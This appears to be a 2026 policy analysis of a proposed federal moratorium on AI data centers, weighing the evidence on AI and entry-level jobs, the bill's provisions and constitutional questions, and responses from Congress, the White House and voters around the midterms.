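A gap this large can still be almost invisible in national totals because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, and about 57 percent of the group worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. The shortfall equals roughly 1 percent of the jobs at these firms, where total employment grew by about 6 percent.

The shortfall is also well below Amodei's 50 percent, though it has grown from 15 percent in July 2025. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. That is only a straight-line projection, and it counts the whole gap as an effect of AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not.

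Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines employment among 22-to-24-year-olds by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, their employment fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

Unemployment data on recent graduates are less alarming. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, then fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The New York Fed had estimated the rate at about 5.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when the signers wrote to Congress.

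In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no statistically significant rise in unemployment, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. However, they used the previous four years as their baseline, so the comparison would miss some of AI's effect if AI had already reduced hiring in those years.

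### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes to work in a restaurant reduces the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. The New York Fed counts such people as underemployed, and 42.5 percent of recent graduates now work in jobs that don't usually require a degree. That share has been high for years, so AI can't explain most of it.

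Timing is a harder problem for the letter's warning. Junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, the Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, and higher rates tend to discourage hiring. Deming suspects remote work. New York Fed researchers also suspect it, partly because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance, CBS News reports. They estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29, from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, according to The Daily Upside.

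The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulty finding work to a general slowdown in hiring. Employers in most industries are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. The information sector, which seems especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, using firms with records going back to 2018. A positive gap means the most exposed group did worse.

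| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference here, but the measure relies on data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker estimates that higher rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but the result is difficult to interpret. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment removes a decline wrongly attributed to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of its real effect.

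The size of the gap also depends on which firms are included. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The payroll result therefore seems reliable for office work but not for the whole economy.

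The best evidence that AI itself plays a role is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not consistently in those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two groups using data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference between occupations.

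### How fast the technology is moving

Employment data lag behind the technology, and the payroll records above end in June 2026. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a more recent picture of what AI can do. It tests AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

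A sixteenfold increase in about a year makes Amodei's forecast harder to dismiss, because the index uses work that people sold. But AI still fails most of the time, and someone has to find and fix the failures, so a score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3 percent of freelancers, let alone of junior employees. A freelance project also comes with a clear description and a finished product, while a junior employee attends meetings, answers to a manager and learns to do a more senior job. The index also doesn't measure demand. If AI makes websites cheaper, customers may order more of them, and some designers could get more work.

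### Would a halt on construction protect jobs?

A moratorium would protect entry-level jobs only if it left AI companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have. The shortage would also have to make AI more expensive or less capable, and employers would have to respond by hiring more people.

Over several years, a halt would probably limit computing power. Berkeley Lab expects data centers to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2026, and existing buildings could not hold all the equipment that would use that much power. The effect would be small at first because existing data centers would keep running, and their owners could replace old servers with more powerful ones. Companies could also build abroad and serve American customers from there.

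More efficient models would offset some of the shortage. If the computing needed for a task halved every year, the same servers could do eight times as much work after three years. But agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question, so demand could grow faster than efficiency.

A shortage would also affect some uses of AI more than others. Providers would raise prices or favor their best-paying customers, and a company hoping to save a salary can pay more than someone making pictures for fun. Free chatbots might therefore be cut back well before office automation.

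A halt could do more to slow the development of new models, since training the largest ones takes so many chips. This is the strongest part of the case, because Amodei's forecast depends on AI continuing to improve. But companies could keep selling their existing models, and researchers could keep improving them with the computing power they already have. Axios also warned that China would keep advancing quickly even if the United States slowed down.

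The link between computing and hiring is the weakest part of the argument. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 percent of firms use AI and only 5 percent report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Most businesses are still experimenting with AI, and their main obstacle seems to be reorganizing their work, so a shortage of computing might change little. A halt could also slow uses of AI that help workers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues associate with slightly higher employment among people over 40, and it would directly eliminate some construction jobs.

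The signers' condition for ending the halt doesn't fit this claim well either. Software running in a data center that met rules on electricity, water and pollution could replace just as many junior employees. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further than the letter by including conditions on job displacement.

The best employment argument for a moratorium is that it might slow automation if computing became the main limit on it. SIEPR's reviewers note that a transformation over three years would be a very different policy problem from one over 20, because workers and governments need time to adapt. Unlike a moratorium, retraining programs or a tax on AI use would also address AI that runs in existing data centers.

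## What would the federal moratorium bill do?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the United States, including half-built ones, until Congress passed new laws on AI and data centers. Congress probably has the power to impose this moratorium. But developers who had to stop work could seek compensation, and the bill has none of the features that usually limit such claims.

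Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) have the same operative wording.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez started from a concern about AI itself, while the letter's signers put electricity and water first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI," to be achieved by halting data centers. All but one of the bill's 16 opening findings concern AI, including one about Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs. The exception is about a data center that Meta is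 building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None of the findings mentions water.

### Which data centers the bill covers

A site can fall under the bill in either of two ways. Under what might be called the AI-use test, it counts if anyone uses it "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale," however small it is. Under the equipment test, a site counts whether or not it runs AI, provided that it can draw more than 20 MW and also has one of two features:

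- wiring that can deliver 20 kilowatts or more, roughly what 17 average homes use, to a single rack (a cabinet of servers);
- a cooling system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them in it.

AI chips usually need that much power and cooling, so the equipment test is presumably meant to cover AI sites whose owners don't say what they run.

Some summaries omit most of these details. For example, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes the halt as applying to data centers that draw 20 MW or more. That description wrongly excludes small AI sites and includes large conventional ones. Three hypothetical facilities show how the tests work.

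| Facility | AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | High-power racks or liquid cooling? | Under the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW site that runs a public chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30 MW air-cooled site with 8-kilowatt racks, for websites and payroll software | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25 MW liquid-cooled research computer that simulates the weather | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot site qualifies only because it runs AI "at scale." The bill doesn't define that phrase or explicitly give any agency the power to define it. A public chatbot with a million users surely qualifies. A hospital that uses a few basement servers to read X-rays probably doesn't, but a court might have to decide.

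The conventional site could easily lose its exemption. Under a literal reading of the bill's phrase "a single server rack," one high-power rack could subject the whole campus to the moratorium. The sponsors probably intended something narrower, since their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), refers to sites that use "high-performance server racks." The moratorium would also apply if a tenant began running AI there at scale. The owner couldn't avoid the 20 MW threshold by splitting the campus into two 15 MW buildings, because the bill counts connected sites under common control as one.

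The research computer falls under the halt although it runs no AI. The bill has no exemption for universities, government laboratories or the military.

### What would have to stop

From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means the ban would also cover projects already under way, a point the letter left open. Crews would have to stop work on a campus that was 90 percent finished, even if the developer had every permit. The bill has no grace period and no procedure for hardship cases.

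The meaning of "upgrading" is less clear. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, refers to "the expansion of existing data centers," but "upgrading" can mean more than expansion. Because the bill defines a data center to include equipment such as server racks, replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. If so, the bill would block the main way companies can add computing power without new buildings. It would also block some changes that the letter's signers would welcome, such as replacing cooling towers with dry coolers or fitting pollution controls to diesel generators.

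The bill would restrict only the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Existing ones could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them. States and towns could also keep approving new projects, so developers could collect permits during the pause. In their letter, the groups asked for a halt to approvals as well.

The halt would cover gas turbines on the site if the data center's owner also owned them. Utilities could still build power plants and lines for data centers that might never open. Other customers would have to pay for them where contracts didn't require the developers to.

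The bill sets no fines or other penalties. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but withholding permits is a weak threat because many data centers need few federal ones. In *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress, Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) explain that permits for on-site energy equipment typically come from state and local governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* adds that no single federal process applies to all such projects. The government would probably have to ask a court to stop any builder who ignored the law. Most large companies would comply anyway, if only because lenders and insurers would insist.

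### What would end the halt

The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to enact one or more laws that "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth with the American people.
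- New and upgraded AI data centers don't raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills.
- They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards, including locally prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts with unions that cover a whole construction project).

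The new legislation would also have to state explicitly that it ends the moratorium. If Congress passed every protection on the list without that statement, the moratorium would continue.

Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet if read strictly. Nearly every large data center harms the environment a little, if only through its backup generators, and useful automation probably always displaces someone. The condition on electricity bills is easier to meet where the grid has spare capacity. In PJM, a law would probably have to require each new data center to bring its own new power supply to avoid pushing up capacity prices.

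The bill doesn't appoint an agency or court to decide whether a later law meets the conditions, so in practice Congress would decide. The conditions are closer to a statement of goals than to a legal test, because one Congress can't bind the next, and an ordinary one-sentence law could end the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The halt would be hard to end because that would take a new law. The House, the Senate and the president would have to agree, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. AI companies can now avoid federal regulation as long as Congress does nothing, but under the bill they would need Congress to act before they could build new data centers.

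### Quarterly reports and an export ban

The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a report every three months on each AI data center in the country, old or new. Each report would cover electricity and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the edge of the site, wastewater, cooling chemicals and noise. It would also cover financing, wages, the number of temporary and permanent jobs, and any agreements over land or utilities.

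This could be one of the most useful parts of the bill, because current national totals are estimates based on the little that operators disclose. Congress could require much of it without a moratorium. Two other bills, S. 1475 and H.R. 6179, would collect data on electricity use and charge fees tied to emissions standards, according to Lawson and colleagues.

The reporting rules have gaps, though. A quarterly water total wouldn't show use on the hottest day, which strains a town's system. Each report must also certify that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing sites have had tax breaks, so their operators couldn't honestly certify this, and the bill doesn't specify what would happen to them.

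The export ban would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, and of products that contain them, for use in AI data centers or other large-scale AI work. It would cover every country without laws "comparable" to the ones that would end the halt at home. Sanders's office says the purpose is to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build a dangerous AI. The ban also addresses the objection that a national moratorium would lead companies to build abroad instead.

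Probably no country has comparable laws, which would have to require government approval of AI products before release, share AI companies' wealth in some way, and regulate data centers. The ban would therefore apply to allies such as Japan and Britain as well as to China. Few new data centers would open in the US either, so American chip companies would lose most of their market for AI hardware at once. The ban would outlast the moratorium, since it would apply to each country until that country passed its own laws.

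Its reach is uncertain, however, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia never passes through the United States, so the effect would depend on how far American export rules extend to foreign-made chips.

### How the bill differs from the letter

The letter that Food & Water Watch sent in December 2025 makes its case in one page, while the bill is a legal text, so some of the differences between them are only in detail, but others are in purpose.

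| | The letter | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | All new ones, including cryptocurrency mines | AI sites of any size, plus sites over 20 MW with high-power racks or liquid cooling |
| Activity halted | Approval and construction | Construction and upgrading, including work under way |
| What ends the halt | "Adequate regulations" | Laws that meet every condition and expressly lift the halt |
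| Electricity prices | A reason for the halt | No increase in consumers' bills |
| Water | A reason for the halt | In the reports, but not a separate condition |
| Climate | A reason for the halt | No worsening of climate change |
| Jobs | A reason for the halt | Policies against displacement, shared wealth, union jobs |
| Safety of AI products | Not mentioned | Federal approval before release |
| Communities | Full protection | Power to approve or reject a site |
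| Subsidies | Not mentioned | None allowed |
| Exports | Not mentioned | Ban on AI hardware for countries without comparable laws |

The bill's halt could end much later than the one the letter calls for. If Congress passed strict rules on electricity costs, water and pollution, many of the letter's signers might be satisfied, but the bill's halt would continue until Congress also set up a system for approving AI products and shared out the industry's wealth.

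The bill covers less cryptocurrency mining than the letter does. It would still allow a new mine that ran no AI and either stayed at or below 20 MW or used ordinary racks and air cooling. The bill is more consistent on jobs, since it makes protection against job displacement a condition for ending the halt.

Food & Water Watch supports the bill despite these differences. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that the group hosted a press conference in November 2026 at which House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill.

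### Does Congress have the power?

Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution. The most relevant here is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have read the clause to cover the channels of that commerce, such as highways, and its instrumentalities, such as trucks. They have also read it to cover economic activity within one state if that activity, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce.

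According to a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, as summarized by the legislative news site Legis1, Congress could regulate the siting and construction of data centers directly, because lower courts have widely treated the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, and data centers are a vital part of it. No court has yet ruled on whether data centers themselves have the same status.

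The argument from economic effects looks at least as strong. Building a data center is plainly a commercial activity, and on the PJM power grid, a new one in Virginia can raise household electricity bills in New Jersey. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), a helpful precedent, the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on strip mining, including on private land.

By contrast, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers data centers "much more local and intrastate," though it accepts that AI policy should largely be federal. It argues that a national moratorium would be an "extraordinary reach" into decisions about individual plots of land, and that the same power might then be used on other issues.

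This is a serious objection to the policy but a weaker legal argument, because the tradition of local control over land use doesn't by itself prevent Congress from acting. Because of that tradition, courts do expect clear language before they conclude that Congress has displaced state authority, but this bill is clear about what it forbids. Local control is also less secure than Cato implies. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that several states have passed laws limiting what municipalities can do about data centers.

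The laws needed to end the halt could raise harder legal questions than the halt itself. Analysts told Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, that the extent of federal authority over data centers was untested. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, expected conflicting claims by states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to end up in court. Davidson's article is about bills on energy costs, and the moratorium bill would require a law of that kind before the halt could end. To guarantee that no data center raises a household's energy bill, Congress would have to deal with retail prices, which state commissions mostly set.

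Congress can't order those commissions to change their prices, because the anti-commandeering doctrine bars it from directing state legislators or officials to act or refrain from acting. It could instead attach conditions to federal grants, or override state law with federal rules that apply to the companies. Likewise, Congress could make community approval a federal requirement for building, but it couldn't order a state to give its towns the power to approve projects.

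The doctrine is a bigger problem for the letter. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. A federal ban on state and local approval of data centers would probably fail for the same reason. The bill avoids the problem by restricting the builders.

The bill would override a state that wanted construction to go ahead, but it would not stop a state from keeping its own moratorium in place for longer. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which praises the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal, calls for any federal rules to guarantee that states and towns can go further. The bill has no such guarantee, so the later laws would have to settle whether they can.

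Companies might try other constitutional arguments. Mondaq's *State regulation of data centers* mentions the Contracts Clause and the First Amendment as possible grounds for challenging state laws. The Contracts Clause restricts only the states, so it wouldn't help against an act of Congress. A free-speech claim would fit the later law better than the halt, because that law would require companies to get the government's permission to release products that write text and make images.

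A moratorium limited to federal property would be legally safest, because the Constitution gives Congress full authority there, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out. But it would not cover most projects.

### Would the government owe developers money?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even though the owner keeps the land.

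The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had frozen building on land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to protect the lake. The Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument that a freeze on all use of their land was automatically a taking, however temporary. It told courts to consider in each case how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of government action was involved. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

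The government would have good arguments under this test, because the halt would apply to a whole industry and owners could still use their land for other purposes, such as warehouses or farming. A company that had only bought land would probably lose.

The owner of a half-built campus would have a stronger claim, and might argue much as ECO TIP West has in North Carolina. According to WilmerHale, the company has sued to overturn Chatham County's moratorium, claiming that it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center because a county permit confirmed that the project was allowed. That suit relies on state law, which Congress could override, but in a claim against the federal government, the same spending would be evidence of what the developer reasonably expected.

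The lack of an end date could make the losses much larger. Suppose an unfinished campus is worth $1 billion if its owner may complete it and $250 million as a site for warehouses. If the halt were certain to end after one year, the owner's main loss would be a year's interest on $1 billion, or about $80 million at 8 percent. If nobody knows whether the halt will ever end, a buyer might offer little more than $250 million, so the loss could approach $750 million. The government could reply that Congress may lift the moratorium at any time, so it is too early to treat the loss as permanent. Courts have also rejected many claims over large drops in property value.

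Local governments usually try to reduce this risk. The newsletter Debate Arguments relays advice from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law to keep moratoria short, apply them only to future projects, exempt pending applications and allow for hardship. The bill does none of these things. *As governments move to pause data center development*, by Vorys, a law firm that advises clients on such disputes, also treats the factual record behind a restriction as important. The bill's findings are mostly quotations from executives and scientists about AI, so Congress would be in a better position if it also gathered evidence on the harm construction does.

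An owner who won a takings claim would normally receive compensation, but the moratorium would stay in place. The main legal risk of the bill is therefore the compensation taxpayers would have to pay after years of litigation. Congress could avoid much of that cost by letting builders finish projects they had already started, but a good deal of new computing power would then come online during the moratorium.

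## How have Congress, the White House and voters responded?

Congress has not voted on a moratorium, and most members of both parties opposed the idea when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. Since the midterms, Congress has passed a permitting law that should make some data centers easier to build, and President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. The public is far more hostile to data centers than Congress is, but most of the evidence is about data centers near people's homes, not a national halt.

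### The moratorium's slow start

Sanders called for a national moratorium in mid-December 2025, about a week after the groups sent their letter. The letter may have prompted him, but electricity prices were already an election issue. In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, Daly (2026) describes opposition to rising power prices as a key factor in Democratic wins in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, a month before the letter.

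When the two sponsors announced the bill on March 25, 2026, Daly thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Some Democrats opposed it. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China.

The bill's most important new supporter so far is Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most energy legislation. On June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, Pallone urged Congress to "take this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium." He spoke at the start of a subcommittee meeting on more modest bills to protect ratepayers, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026).

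Pallone's colleagues did not follow him. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the idea remained "radioactive." Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not discussed the idea with Pallone and that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

Support has since grown but still seems limited. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), published ten days after the midterms, reports that "several other Democrats" besides Ocasio-Cortez back the House bill. One is Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor.

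Moratoriums also divided Democratic candidates and became a litmus test for some voters, especially progressives, according to The McDowell News' *Data center issue splits Dems ahead of midterms*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Haley Stevens, the most centrist Democrat in Michigan's Senate primary, supported building data centers as long as they paid for their own resources.

### Rival bills

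Most members of Congress who responded to the backlash focused on electricity costs. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which has gone furthest, would direct states to consider standards that make data centers and other very large customers pay for the grid upgrades they require. States would have one year to begin considering the standards and two years to finish, but could reject them.

The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16 (date from Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). The next day, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because its standards would be voluntary. He offered his own bill, which would force large customers to finance the infrastructure they need, but a Republican blocked it, according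 to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

A second attempt failed on September 30, when the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor, including both senators from Georgia. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calling the bill "toothless." The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win in an election year.

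Both criticisms have some merit. Republicans did want a vote they could show to angry constituents, and almost every House Democrat had already supported the same text. But Husted exaggerated when he claimed the bill was the only available way to "lower electricity prices". At most, it would keep some future costs off household bills, and only in states that chose to adopt the standards.

The other bills have made less progress.

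| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Make states consider charging large customers for grid upgrades | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
| Heinrich's alternative | Make large customers finance the grid infrastructure they need | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| GRID Act | Require data centers to have their own power source and to disclose their utility use | Introduced in February 2026 |
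| Protecting Ratepayers Act | Require new and existing data centers to get power and water from independent sources | In committee as of September |
| Clean Cloud Act | Set an emissions standard for power used by data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and use the revenue to reduce utility bills | In committee as of September |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Make large AI data centers publish their energy use, water use and emissions, and restrict a tax break | In committee as of September |
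| No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act | Permanently bar AI data centers from federal land | In committee as of September |

Another proposal, the Data Center Bill of Rights from August, would let communities reject data centers. Several of these bills overlap with the conditions that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill sets for ending the moratorium, so members of Congress can support much of what the moratorium's backers want without supporting the moratorium.

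### The White House and the companies

The Trump administration wants more data centers built quickly. In summer 2025, Trump signed an executive order to speed up construction. In January 2026, Michigan Public (2026) described Trump and David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, as outspoken about the need for more data centers and looser regulation of AI. In a plan released that March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome, but also listed preventing a surge in electricity costs as a goal.

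The administration has relied mainly on industry promises to address electricity bills. That month Trump invited large technology companies to the White House to sign what he calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to pay for infrastructure upgrades. Trump said the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise their electricity prices. By September more than 300 utilities, cooperatives, technology companies and others had signed.

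By making the pledge, companies concede much of the critics' argument about costs, since they would have little reason to make it if other customers were in no danger of paying. But the pledge is voluntary, and in the PJM region new demand can raise prices for everyone even when a data center pays for its own power lines. Trump has also supported writing parts of the pledge into law. Newsweek reports that he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act.

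Trump defended the industry more loudly as opposition spread over the summer. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, calls him perhaps its biggest booster. In August, Trump posted that communities should reject data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor," according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

Business groups put most of their effort into federal permitting. Brendan Bechtel, who chairs the regulation committee of the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for more than 250 chief executives, called durable permitting reform "the single biggest thing that could help enable" the expansion of AI and energy infrastructure. Symons (2026), who opposes the permitting law, quotes him in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* and says the energy and technology industries spend $1 million a day lobbying for such a law.

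Labor unions also supported the permitting law, including the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members wire data centers and build power lines. Their support is awkward for the moratorium's sponsors, who made union construction jobs a condition for ending the halt. An electrician might well prefer work on a data center now to a guarantee of union work after a pause with no end date.

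### Republicans against the administration

Some Republicans disagree with Trump on data centers. In December 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis rejected the idea that the right policy was to give big technology companies "whatever they want." Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July 2026 that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums and that people in his state were "on fire" about data centers.

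Others changed their emphasis as the election approached. Husted and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, had both backed data centers. By June they were saying that the companies should offset the electricity they used, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* reports that some other Republicans took firmly pro-AI positions because they feared losing to China.

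The clearest break came after the Republicans' election defeat. In the second week of November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to act on data centers while it still had its majority, and his plans included a moratorium. He had already cosponsored the GRID Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in February. Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a post-election meeting that Republicans had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers, Symons reports.

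These critics have not united behind a national halt. Marshall was talking about local pauses, DeSantis about favors to technology companies, and Roberts about political strategy. Matt Hasan, an economist who advises on AI, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability was not the same as "one prepared to halt construction nationally." Only Hawley among these Republicans has clearly called for more than local limits.

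### What people told pollsters

In a Gallup survey from spring 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community. Among Democrats, 56 percent were strongly opposed, compared with 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*.

An Economist/YouGov poll from late August found that 61 percent of respondents opposed a data center being built where they live, according to GovTech's *Data Centers Become a Bipartisan Flashpoint Ahead of Midterms*. This doesn't necessarily mean opposition fell over the summer, because Gallup asked about AI data centers in particular, and differences in wording and method can easily move a result by several points. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the trend as a swing from cautious optimism to largely negative views.

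People's reasons for opposing data centers resemble those in the December letter. Gallup found that the effect on resources was the leading reason, and half of respondents mentioned environmental concerns. Brookings lists electricity rates, water use and job creation as worries shared across parties. The letter may have helped spread these arguments, but residents near proposed sites were already making them, so the similarity is weak evidence of its influence.

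After the midterms, Sanders wrote that a majority of Americans want a moratorium and that Democrats "must deliver." The Gallup and YouGov results can't establish that a majority wants one, because they measure opposition to a nearby data center. Someone who objects to the noise and the power lines may not mind the same data center in another county, or may only want the company to pay for its own electricity. Others might support a national halt because they object to AI itself, even if no data center is ever proposed near them. A poll that offered a choice between a national moratorium, stricter rules and no change would be a much better test.

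The opposition was well organized, with 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, 2026. But the number of events doesn't measure turnout, and neither a protest against a single project nor a poll answer is a vote for a national moratorium.

### The midterms

Democrats won the Senate and a landslide majority in the House on November 3. During the campaign, Democratic candidates and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, and Brookings found that candidates in both parties were increasingly running such ads. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties "racing to distance themselves" from projects that their own leaders had courted.

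In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline." Graham had received $4.5 million in AI industry money. In Ohio, Husted lost to former senator Sherrod Brown, whose ads accused him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

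It is much harder to show that data centers caused any of these results. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, though they were not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In an NBC News poll from October, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

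These two results are compatible because voters can care about many things, and the largest group in the NBC poll named the cost of living, which includes electricity bills. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues on this basis that anger about data centers fed a wider anger about prices. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of data centers very hard to separate from that of inflation.

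CBS News also found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. This could happen even if the issue changed nobody's vote, because opposition is more common among Democrats. Suppose an electorate has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, who all vote for their own party. If 43 of the Democrats and 33 of the Republicans oppose a data center nearby, then 57 percent of the opponents (43 of 76) vote Democratic. The exit polls are consistent with something like this, since most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

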